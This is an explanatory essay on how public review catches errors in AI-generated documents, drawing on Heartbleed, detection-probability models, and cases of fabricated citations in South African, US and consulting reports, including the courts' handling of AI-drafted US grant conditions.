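# Public review as a check on errors in AI-generated content

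## What public review is and how it is meant to catch errors

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on the use of AI agents in business. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, found invented and mangled citations in the report, and KPMG withdrew it (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*).

GPTZero had no part in writing the report and needed nobody's permission to check it. This is an example of public review, sometimes called many-eyes review, in which people outside the body that made a document or system examine it, and anyone, or at least a wide group, can take part. Reviewers look for two kinds of error. A fabricated citation is a reference to a source that does not exist, or whose title, authors or journal a person or model made up. A patient reader with a search engine can usually expose one. An error of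 substance is a wrong claim, number or inference, or an omission, and catching one tends to take some knowledge of the subject.

Public review takes several forms. In a public consultation, a government body publishes a draft and asks anyone interested to comment before it decides. In a bug bounty, an organisation offers to pay outside researchers who report security flaws. In open peer review, a journal or conference publishes the referees' reports on a paper, and in some versions any reader can add one. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write corrections to posts, and X displays a correction only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

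### The checks that come before it

Errors in AI output face other checks before the public sees them. Developers train a model to prefer accurate answers, then test it before release, often on questions with known answers. These tests indicate roughly how often the model makes errors, but they cannot show whether any particular paragraph it writes later is correct. The person who asked for the text can then read it before passing it on.

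How often people check AI output is uncertain. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never do. These answers are self-reported, so the true share who check may well be lower. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, but the researchers point out that nothing would prompt such a check if all the errors in a text were hard to spot.

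The errors that reach the public are the ones that earlier checks missed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models outside audits of AI agents from the same premise, treating an audit's contribution as the share it catches of the faults that the maker missed. That share may be well below what the same auditor would catch in work that nobody had checked, because whatever caused the maker to miss a fault may cause the auditor to miss it too.

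### Raymond's claim and Heartbleed

The case for public review comes mostly from software. In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of his book *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond tried to explain why the Linux operating system worked so well. Linux is open source, meaning that anyone may read and change its code. Early on, its founder, Linus Torvalds, sometimes released more than one new version a day, with bugs still in them, and let users look for the bugs. Raymond's explanation, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," became a slogan.

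Raymond argued that adding testers helps with a hard bug because people differ, not because a crowd makes the bug simpler. Each tester uses the program slightly differently and brings different tools, so a larger group is more likely to include someone whose tools suit the bug. Testers need little coordination, so adding more of them creates little extra work. They also select themselves. Someone who sends in a plausible fix has used the software, learned how it works and struggled with the problem, and probably has something useful to offer.

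There is decent evidence that different people catch different errors. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 bug bounty programs on HackerOne. It found that any one researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given program, but that the total grew slightly faster than the number of researchers (to the power 1.1, so programs with twice the researchers had about 2.1 times the bugs found). However, this compares different programs, and those that draw more researchers may also have more bugs to find, so the result does not show what would happen if one program doubled its number of researchers.

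Raymond's own evidence was weaker. He argued that if the claim were false, a system as complex as the Linux kernel, changed by so many people, should at some point have collapsed because of undiscovered bugs, and it had not. But this only tests for bugs that make a program collapse, and a program can run normally with some serious flaws.

The standard counterexample is a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library of encryption code that a large part of the web relies on. On December 31, 2011, its developers added a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords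 and encryption keys. One of the project's core developers had reviewed the change and missed the error.

OpenSSL released a version containing the flaw, later named Heartbleed, on March 14, 2012. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it in March 2014, and OpenSSL disclosed it on April 7. Anyone could have read the faulty code during those two years. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al., 2014) estimates that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100.

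Defenders of open source replied that nobody had really been looking at the code. Scientific American's *Heartbleed Shows Government Must Lead on Internet Security* blamed a "major eyeball shortage", saying that four people maintained OpenSSL on less than $1 million a year. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, said of this and similar flaws that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security*. Steve Marquess of the OpenSSL Software Foundation told CACM magazine that the adage is valid but that its key part is "enough eyes".

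They are probably right about Heartbleed. The Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the flaw independently less than two weeks after Mehta did, which suggests that it was not very hard to find once capable people looked. But the reply leaves the slogan with little practical use. If "enough" means however many it takes, the slogan can never be wrong, and someone deciding whether to trust a piece of open code cannot tell whether enough people have examined it yet.

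Raymond first wrote that every problem "will be transparent to somebody". Torvalds objected that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. Heartbleed was later an example of a bug that was harder to find than to fix. The repair was a single check that discards a message whose stated length is too long.

### The four steps

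For public review to prevent the harm that an error would do, four things have to happen:

1. Someone looks. A person outside the body that made the document examines the part that contains the error.
2. Someone notices. That person recognises the error as an error and reports it.
3. Someone sorts the report from the wrong ones. Other reports will be false positives, meaning reported errors that turn out not to be errors, and the responsible team has to tell them apart. This sorting is known as triage.
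4. The correction arrives before the harm. It has to reach the people who would otherwise act on the error.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so their chances of success multiply. (*Who Audits Whom* uses a similar product of a catch rate, a reporting probability and a factor for the evidence the auditor has.) If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works about 41% of the time. Perfect noticing would raise that only to about 51%. If the chance that anyone looks is 5%, the whole chain can't work more than 5% of the time, however well the later steps are done.

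Public review depends on people examining a document closely, which a large number of potential readers does not guarantee. Those who do usually have a reason: GPTZero sells AI detection, and bounty hunters want the money. Their attention also declines over time. In the bounty programs that Maillart and colleagues studied, most discoveries came within weeks of the launch, and new programs drew researchers away from old ones. The discovery rate fell roughly as time to the power −0.4, which would put week sixteen at about a third of week one.

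When a public consultation closes without objections, outsiders should be wary of assuming the content is correct, because they cannot easily tell whether reviewers found no errors or never looked. Durumeric and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale with their tool for finding internet servers that still had Heartbleed. The tool recorded a server as safe if the test timed out, and they estimated that this wrongly marked between 6.5% and 10.5% of servers as safe.

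Sorting matters because a reviewer can achieve a perfect detection rate (the share of the errors present that a reviewer or group finds) by flagging everything. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* acknowledges that its formula has no term for false alarms, and recommends that anyone grading a real auditor also measure the rate of false alarms. The responsible team has to spend time on each false alarm, and if there are too many, it may not get to the real errors.

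Heartbleed was fixed faster than most errors. Within 48 hours of disclosure, all of the 100 most popular sites had installed the fix. Yet attempts to exploit the flaw began within 24 hours of disclosure and eventually came from almost 700 sources, and nearly two months later 3% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Publishing a correction does not ensure that it reaches everyone who needs it. Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues notified the operators of servers that were still exposed, in two waves so that they could compare those already notified with those still waiting. The notice raised the rate of patching by 47%. With the KPMG report, the delay came before the errors were discovered. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*, covered the discovery in mid-June 2026, about eight months after the KPMG report was published, and anyone who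 relied on the report in the meantime had no warning.

### The chance that someone notices

A simple formula describes the noticing step. Suppose each reviewer who looks has a probability *p* of finding a given error. Each then misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* reviewers work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and so the probability that at least one finds it is

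1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If four reviewers work independently and each has a probability *p* = 0.3 of finding an error, the chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The chance that at least one finds it is about 0.76.

The 0.3 is a realistic middle value for people who are checking on purpose. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) collected results on software inspections, in which people read code or documents to find defects. The median inspection found 30% of them, with a range of 8.5% to 92.7%. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted the same formula to 11 studies of user interfaces and got an average of 0.31 per evaluator or test user. The figure varied a lot with the evaluators' expertise. For one telephone banking system, *p* was 0.21 for evaluators without special training,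 0.38 for usability specialists, and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. Four evaluators from the untrained group would find about 61% of the problems, and four from the most expert group would find 97%.

The chance that at least one reviewer finds an error depends heavily on how hard the error is to see:

| Chance per reviewer (*p*) | 1 reviewer | 4 reviewers | 16 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
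|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.76 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

These numbers rest on two assumptions. One is that a reviewer who misses an error doesn't make the next reviewer any more or less likely to miss it. Nielsen and Landauer saw signs in their data that people tended slightly to find the same problems. When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the formula overestimates how many they will find.

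The other assumption is that every error is equally hard to find, so that *p* is the same for all of them. Suppose half the errors in a document are easy to find (*p* = 0.55) and half are hard (*p* = 0.05). The average is still 0.3, but four reviewers now find about 57% of the errors rather than 76%, because they keep finding the same easy ones. Real errors do vary like this. In one of the studies, 15 people trying out an office software package ran into 145 different problems, 76 of which affected only one person each.

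*n* is the number of people who examine the text. OpenSSL had an enormous number of users, but *n* may have been close to one for the faulty lines.

### What AI-generated content changes

None of this is specific to AI, but AI makes the first three steps (looking, noticing and sorting) harder, partly because it increases the volume of text to check. Writing a long report used to take far longer than checking it, which limited how much there was to check. A model can write one in minutes, while the number of willing reviewers stays about the same. Suppose volunteers can manage 400 careful readings a month. If they divide these evenly among 100 documents, each document gets four readers, who together find 76% of the errors at *p* = 0.3. With 4,000 documents, at least nine in ten get no reader, and the share of errors found drops to about 3%. Models can generate error reports just as quickly,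 which adds to the work of sorting them.

In a June 2026 Techdirt post tagged *hallucinations*, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, named five supposed EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted in the previous two months. None of them exists. Richman notes that media companies use AI to write news because it costs less than paying journalists. The EFF could easily spot the invented experts because it knows its own staff, but an ordinary reader would have had no particular reason to doubt the quotes.

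The other reason is that a language model writes fluently and formats its references properly whether or not the content is right. When people write, care in one respect often goes with care in another, so clumsy prose and botched references have given readers a rough warning that the facts may be unreliable too. Without that warning, readers are less likely to notice errors and also less likely to look for them, because many people decide what to check by whether something seems off. Kelley and colleagues add that people's inclination to check may change as models improve and their mistakes become fewer or more subtle. If people check less, more of the remaining errors will get past the user and be left for the public to find.

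## South Africa's draft AI policy and other government reports with fabricated references

On April 10, 2026, South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national policy on AI and gave the public two months to comment. At least six of its 67 references cited articles that do not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft after 16 days.

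Most of the dates come from SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), published by the government's news service, and from MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026):

- March 25: the Cabinet approved the draft for public comment, in a decision combined with a special sitting on April 1.
- April 10: the department published the draft in the Government Gazette, with a deadline of June 10 for comments.
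- April 24: Article One, a civic group that promotes public participation in government, wrote to Malatsi with a list of six references that it said did not exist.
- April 25: the news outlet News24 reported that the draft contained invented references.
- April 26: Malatsi withdrew the draft.

### Who found the references

Outsiders found the fabricated references and officials confirmed them, but accounts differ on who deserves the credit. SAnews opened its report by attributing the withdrawal to "an internal process", and Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* also began with internal checks. Malatsi's statement, however, places the "revelations" before the department's inquiries, and he told a parliamentary committee the same on May 26. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, he said the department's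 own processes had flagged nothing until News24's reporting prompted it to check.

It is less clear which outsider noticed the problem first. In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, Article One's director, Tyronne McCrindle, recalls that he first wrote to the minister that week to ask for a longer comment period. Days later, someone he does not name told him that the reference list included a nonexistent journal. He looked more closely and found six suspicious references. When the minister's office would not commit to an extension, he wrote again and included them. Meanwhile, News24 had asked the editors of three real journals on the list, who confirmed that they had never published the cited articles. News24 must have begun checking before its story came out, so either could have been first.

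None of these accounts credits a formal response to the consultation. McCrindle's letter comes closest, since he read the draft because of the consultation and wrote to the minister while it was open. However, his letter was about the deadline, and he presented the fake references as another reason to extend it. The consultation helped indirectly by putting the text in front of McCrindle and News24 before it became policy.

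Malatsi told the broadcaster SABC that he had reviewed the draft "a lot of times" and missed the fabricated references, and the Cabinet had approved it. *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from his later admission. Dozens of people may have reviewed the policy proposals, but probably almost nobody checked the reference list. A longer consultation might not have changed that much. The department's 2024 framework for the policy drew only 32 submissions, including ones from Microsoft and Huawei, and companies like these have more reason to study the proposed rules than the bibliography.

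How the references got into the draft is still unclear. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the department's director-general, told the committee that they came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish. When the committee's chairperson asked whether the fake references had been in that document, she did not confirm it. She also said that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft without disclosing it. I think ChatGPT is the more likely source, because all six titles that MyBroadband lists mention South Africa and a Chilean document seems unlikely to have cited them.

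### What has happened to the policy since

The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported. According to ITWeb, the formal notice took effect on June 12, two days after the original deadline for comments.

Malatsi appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the draft's positions, evidence and references, while the department still writes it. The department first aimed to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027, but by late October that date had slipped. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the draft was due before the Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards. In November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief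 Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

The draft was withdrawn before it could become policy, but the withdrawal also cut short the public's examination of everything else in it. In the same correspondence, McCrindle had complained that the draft did not deal with jurisdiction over global technology companies, although Google and Meta were already arguing, in a dispute with South Africa's Information Regulator, that the country's law does not apply to them. If he is right, this omission is a substantive error, and arguably a more important one than six bad references. Spotting it took some knowledge of that dispute. Malatsi's withdrawal statement dealt only with the references.

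### How a reader checks a reference

One of the six references was to an article by A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh, "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability", in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, volume 41, issue 2, pages 207–217 (2022). The journal is real and the format is correct. A reader could check it as follows:

1. Search for the exact title, in quotation marks, in an ordinary search engine and in one for academic work, such as Google Scholar. Most real articles turn up at this point.
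2. If the reference includes a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that publishers register for an article), enter it at the DOI system's website. A real code leads to the article.
3. Go to the journal's website, open volume 41, issue 2, and see which article is on pages 207–217.
4. Look at the named authors' lists of publications, or write to them.
5. Ask the journal's editor whether the article ever appeared.
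6. If the source does exist, open it and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

A failed title search is weak evidence by itself, because the drafters may have mistyped or translated the title, and some genuine reports were never put online. The third step gives much stronger evidence, since the contents of a published issue rarely change. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, applied the first three steps to a reference in a US government report on children's health. The title search found no such article, and the DOI led to an error page. The cited issue of *JAMA Pediatrics* had a different article, by different authors, in that place.

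A reader can complete the first five steps without knowing about AI policy or medicine, and without access to the department that wrote the document. Anyone can generally see a journal's tables of contents, even when the articles cost money. The sixth step is harder because the reader has to understand both the source and the claim.

A reviewer can discover that a reference list has a problem by checking a random sample. If 6 of 67 references are fake, a sample of 10 has a 64% chance of including at least one fake, and a sample of 20 has an 89% chance. The chance that a sample of *k* references includes none is the number of ways to choose *k* from the 61 others, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all 67. At three minutes per reference, checking 10 would take half an hour and checking 20 would take an hour. Anyone in the department or the Cabinet could have done this before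 April 10.

### How errors came to light elsewhere

The report that Tuquero checked is known as the MAHA report, after the slogan "Make America Healthy Again". The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released it on May 22, 2025. A week later the news site NOTUS reported problems with at least seven of its citations. Four were to papers that do not exist, and three misdescribed real ones. The Washington Post then found web addresses in the footnotes that contained "oaicite", text that ChatGPT sometimes leaves in its output and that any reader could have searched for.

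*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two government reports by the consulting firm Deloitte, published in the same year, that reportedly contained fabricated references. One was a 237-page study of Australia's welfare system, published in July, in which a researcher found references to nonexistent papers and an invented quote from a court judgment. The other was a 526-page health workforce plan that cost nearly C$1.6 million, which the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published in May. On November 22 the *Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that the plan cited made-up papers and credited real researchers with work they had not done. One of those researchers, Gail Tomblin Murphy, said she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

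ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published threat reports in 2025 that also contained bad references. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* puts the number of incorrect footnotes in one of them at 26 out of 492, or about 5%. Some of these may not have been fabricated, since a broken or mistaken link also makes a footnote incorrect.

| Document | Who found the errors | Days from publication to discovery | Outcome |
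|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy (April 2026) | Article One and News24 | 14–15 | Minister withdrew it; new draft due in 2027 |
| US MAHA report (May 2025) | NOTUS | 7 | Government replaced the fake references and changed some claims |
| Deloitte report for Australia (July 2025) | A researcher | About 60 at most | Deloitte revised it and gave a partial refund |
| Deloitte report for Newfoundland and Labrador (May 2025) | The *Independent* | 175–205 | Deloitte said it would correct the citations and stood by its recommendations |
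| ENISA threat reports (2025) | Outside researchers | Unclear | ENISA corrected some links |

The same simple check would have exposed the errors in all of these documents, yet discovery took a week in one case and about half a year in another. The delay seems to depend more on how many people care about a document than on how well its errors are hidden, though a handful of cases can't establish this. The MAHA report had a famous sponsor and national press coverage, while a provincial workforce plan probably had few readers outside the health service. KPMG's report on AI agents, which nobody exposed for about eight months, fits the same pattern.

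The table includes only documents whose errors someone found, so we can't calculate a detection rate from it. Public review could have caught five of six such documents or five of a hundred. The delays in the table are also probably shorter than is typical, because a document whose fake references take five years to come to light isn't in the table yet.

The selection also makes internal checks look worse than they are. When an official notices a fake reference before publication, they delete it and no journalist hears about it. Officials may therefore catch some of these errors, even though outsiders made all five discoveries.

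Similar doubts apply within a single document. Article One and News24 identified at least six fabricated references in the South African draft, but The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed whether the other references are genuine.

### What happens to the claim when the footnote changes

A fake reference leaves open whether the sentence it supports is true. The revised MAHA report shows how differently this can turn out. Tuquero compared the two versions:

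- The original put anxiety symptoms among adolescents at about 20–25% and depressive symptoms at 15–20%, citing an article that does not exist. The replacement source, from the health research organisation KFF, gave 21% and 17%. The claim was roughly right.
- The original cited two nonexistent articles on drug advertising, and linked advertisements for antidepressants to inappropriate requests from parents. The new version has a vaguer claim, that advertising "is believed to encourage" more use of such drugs, and rests it on a 2006 study with data from 1994 to 2001.
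- The original had a figure of 25–40% for overprescription in mild asthma. Harold Farber, the supposed first author of the source, told NOTUS that this overgeneralised his research. The revised report has no figure.

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt had called the errors "formatting issues" that did not negate the report's substance. That is defensible for the first claim but not for the other two, where the government changed what it asserted.

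Deloitte responded much as Leavitt had, saying in both countries that the corrections did not affect its findings. This could be true if the findings had other support. But the *Independent* found that the Newfoundland report had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness, and a reader may reasonably wonder what those conclusions were based on if removing the papers did not change them.

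Replacing a fake source also reverses the usual order of research, in which a researcher reads the evidence and then writes the claim. Someone repairing a footnote already has the claim and looks for a source that agrees with it, and may not notice or mention the sources that disagree. The repaired footnote will pass all six of the checks above, so readers may find it harder to tell that anything was wrong than before the correction.

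### An error with a real source

An electricity report from Hawaiʻi had an AI error that the first five checks could not have caught. The economist Michael Roberts and the doctoral student Ethan Hartley published it on June 29, 2026, on the website of the University of Hawaiʻi Economic Research Organization (UHERO). They concluded that the island of Oʻahu needs no new fuel-burning power plants and that large solar farms would be cheaper. Governor Josh Green, who supports a gas plant proposed by the Japanese company JERA, called the report "baloney".

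Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *UHERO fellow admits error in energy report came from AI* (2026) reports that only one group, Hawaiian Electric, contacted Roberts about a specific error. The local utility, which had its own plans to upgrade a power plant, pointed out that the report used old prices for solar power. The report gave 8 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2018 price, while the current price was 21 to 23 cents (Civil Beat, 2026).

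Roberts quickly published a correction, which introduced the AI error. The corrected report stated that contract prices for solar power with storage on the US mainland had been "flat to falling" between 2018 and 2024. In fact, they had doubled. Roberts had taken the claim from an AI assistant's summary of a study by Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, and had not checked it. "It looked right to me," he said.

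After recognising this mistake, Roberts audited the whole report and found several more, including one that inflated the cost of JERA's project. He withdrew the report on July 7. The false price trend had been public for about a week at most, but it isn't clear that public review caught it, as neither news outlet names an outsider who reported it. Hawaiian Electric's complaint was about a different error, which Roberts and Hartley had made in the original. However, that complaint prompted a bad correction, which led to the audit that found the other errors.

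The Berkeley Lab study exists, so searching for it would not have revealed the error. To catch it, a reader had to open the study and compare its prices with the sentence in the report. Most readers would have had little reason to do so, because a claim that solar prices are flat or falling sounds plausible.

University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Faculty author temporarily withdraws UHERO report on Hawaiʻi's electricity future* (2026), the official announcement, attributes the withdrawal to Roberts's wish to "correct identified errors" and does not mention AI. It adds that UHERO is reviewing its publication standards. Reports by UHERO's fellows do not always go through peer review, and its director, Carl Bonham, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that relying on the author's own care is "not enough" for much of the organisation's work. He also wanted to avoid checks so onerous "that we never publish anything".

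Roberts invited his critics to send him any other problems, and joked that the report might now get "the best peer review ever". After the withdrawal, the Hawaiʻi State Energy Office (HSEO) published a long critique. Some of its points are easy to verify. For example, the report described H-Power, a plant that burns Honolulu's waste, as "zero carbon", but the plant emitted about 378,000 tons of CO2 equivalent in 2023, according to federal data. Other points depend on information that most readers lack. Based on "information currently available" to the office, HSEO put the cost of JERA's project at about $2 billion, including the gas import facilities, whereas the report appeared to assume $2.4 billion plus the cost of those facilities.

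The largest dispute is about judgement. The report assumed 5,243 megawatts of large-scale solar on 31,500 acres of Oʻahu, which currently has about 357 megawatts. HSEO considers this unrealistic, given the competing uses for land and the opposition that much smaller projects have met. Roberts still thinks that solar is the cheapest option and that the corrections will not change this. HSEO is part of a state government whose governor backs the gas plant, but that doesn't make its objections wrong. News24 could find out whether an article existed by asking the journal's editor, but sorting these complaints requires detailed knowledge of power grids and land use on Oʻahu, and even an expert might be unable to say which of them are errors.

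## AI-drafted rules in US agencies: public comment and the courts

When Malatsi withdrew South Africa's draft AI policy, his statement did not address McCrindle's complaint about the policy's substance. If a US federal agency ignored a serious objection while writing a regulation, a court could strike down the regulation.

The procedure that makes this possible is notice and comment. It comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law on how federal agencies make binding rules. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, divides it into three steps, and a possible lawsuit adds a fourth:

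1. The agency publishes a notice of the rule it proposes, normally with a preamble giving its reasons and evidence. For the more important rules, a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews the draft first.
2. Anyone can send in comments until a deadline that the agency sets.
3. The agency considers the comments and publishes a final rule, along with its answers to the significant ones.
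4. People or organisations that the rule harms can ask a federal court to set it aside.

A comment is significant, roughly, if it would give the agency a reason to change the rule if it were correct. "I oppose this" needs no answer, but a comment pointing out that the agency took its estimate of lives saved from a nonexistent study almost certainly does. In an ordinary consultation, officials can often leave such a comment unanswered.

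Courts ask whether the agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious". Judges are supposed to consider only whether the rule is reasonable and the agency has reasonably explained it, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. An agency can fail this test by relying on factors that Congress did not intend, ignoring an important part of the problem, giving an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reaching a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), for example, the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to a concern that commenters had raised.

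An agency that must answer a comment can still reject it, and the evidence on how often comments change a rule is thin. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. But it studied whether rules moved in the direction commenters wanted, not whether agencies fixed the factual errors that commenters pointed out. Aida mentions some scholars' view that agencies become attached to a proposal long before the public sees it, and calls the empirical picture somewhat unclear. She also notes that courts have a test for when a final rule differs so much from the proposal that the agency must ask for comments again, which suggests that agencies do sometimes change their proposals.

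### Fabricated citations in grant conditions

The Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program pays local governments and nonprofits to teach teenagers how to avoid pregnancy. Congress reserves about three-quarters of the money for repeating programs that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. On June 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two funding notices with new conditions, including lessons in abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how a healthy body functions. Three days later, HHS cancelled most of the existing grants (53 of 66, according to Common Dreams), saying they did not fit its priorities.

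The notices cited seven articles. In Hennepin County's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion* (2026), filed on July 15, the plaintiffs told the court that two of the seven did not exist and that three others had not appeared in the journals named. The plaintiffs were Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington state, Planned Parenthood of the Heartland, and SIECUS, an organisation that promotes sex education. As evidence, they submitted a declaration by Kate Talmor examining each faulty reference. The plaintiffs therefore seem to deserve the credit for finding the errors, which they did within 22 days of publication. Three of them had just lost grants, which gave them an unusually strong reason to check the references.

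They also checked whether the articles supported HHS's claims. The three misplaced references resembled real articles that the same authors had published elsewhere. HHS might have said that it had merely named the wrong journals, but correcting the names would have left two errors of substance. HHS had cited one article on how adolescents make decisions, but the article was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners. It had cited another, a review of family planning methods based on fertility awareness, to support a claim that girls who learn body literacy are "much more likely to remain abstinent", which the article did not show.

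Some of HHS's claims had no citations. For example, HHS wanted boys to learn how "repeated or artificially stimulated arousal" may affect brain development, but cited nothing to support this. Someone who checked only the citations would have missed it.

HHS had not asked the public to comment on the conditions, and it probably did not have to, because Section 553 exempts grants from notice and comment. HHS had waived that exemption in 1971 but took it back in March 2025. Potential applicants could send questions, and HHS published answers on July 9. When one asked which existing programs would satisfy the body-literacy condition, HHS declined to name any.

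The lawsuit therefore took the place of a comment period, but fewer people could take part, because only someone harmed by an agency's action can sue, while anyone can comment on a proposed rule. HHS argued that the plaintiffs did not qualify, partly because it believed that none of them had applied or planned to apply for the new grants, although King County had applied for one. Langreo (2026) reported in *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* that HHS also called the case premature because it had not yet decided who would get the money. In Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), the plaintiffs complained that HHS had hardly defended the policy itself and had only promised that a later review of the record would show that its reasoning was sound.

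### What the court stopped

On August 19, Judge Christopher Cooper granted part of the plaintiffs' request. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the new policy until he makes a final ruling. HealthDay (2026) reported that Cooper, like the plaintiffs, counted two citations that were apparently invented and three that were missing from the journals named. He called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". His suspicion is reasonable, but nobody has shown that HHS used AI to write the notices.

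The false citations probably did not decide the case. Public Citizen, which represented some of the plaintiffs, quotes the opinion at length in *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program*. Cooper's main reasons were that HHS had imposed conditions Congress did not intend, that it had not explained them, and that, on the evidence before him, teaching abstinence alone does not generally work. Judge Beryl Howell had already struck down a previous set of conditions for the same program in October 2025, finding that HHS had given no reasoning or evidence for them, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judge Cuts Trump HHS Teen Pregnancy Prevention Grant Conditions* (2025).

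The ruling came 57 days after HHS published the notices and 36 days after the plaintiffs sued, which is fast for a court. It came in time to stop HHS from using the new criteria to award grants, although the application deadline had already passed. Cooper did not restore the grants, worth about $67 million, for programs that HHS had cancelled in June. He thought that question probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears disputes over money owed under government contracts. The plaintiffs had argued that their agreements with HHS were not contracts.

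By then, Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had announced ten layoffs. King County had spent three years evaluating a program for young men in the legal and child welfare systems, but HHS had cut off the money before the study was finished. On September 2 the plaintiffs asked the court to have funds held, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings, and the two sides were still arguing about the request in mid-September.

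### The Transportation Department's plan

It is unclear whether AI wrote the HHS notices. The Department of Transportation has been more open, at least with its own staff, about wanting AI to write its rules.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported on the plan, using department records and interviews with six employees. The department had held a demonstration the previous month for more than 100 staff. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed keywords into a version of Google's Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Three people who were there said he was not very worried about false statements in the output because staff would proofread it.

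The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told a meeting that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, although writing a complex rule can take months or years.

The case for the plan is that rulemaking is slow and much of the writing is routine. One employee recalled the presenter describing most of what goes into a preamble as "word salad". That seems like a poor description, since the preamble is where the agency gives its evidence and where a court will look for its reasons. The department regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. Mike Horton, its acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules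 and warned that people would get hurt.

Proofreading also needs people who know the subject, and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. The remaining staff might catch a reference to a nonexistent study if they look it up, but an omission is harder to find because there is nothing on the page to correct.

The plan's outcome is unclear. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) still wrote only that the department was reportedly planning to use Gemini. He added that the Treasury had disclosed a tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE),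 a Trump administration cost-cutting body that has since disbanded, also wanted to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis wrote in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the expected flood of repeals had yet to appear.

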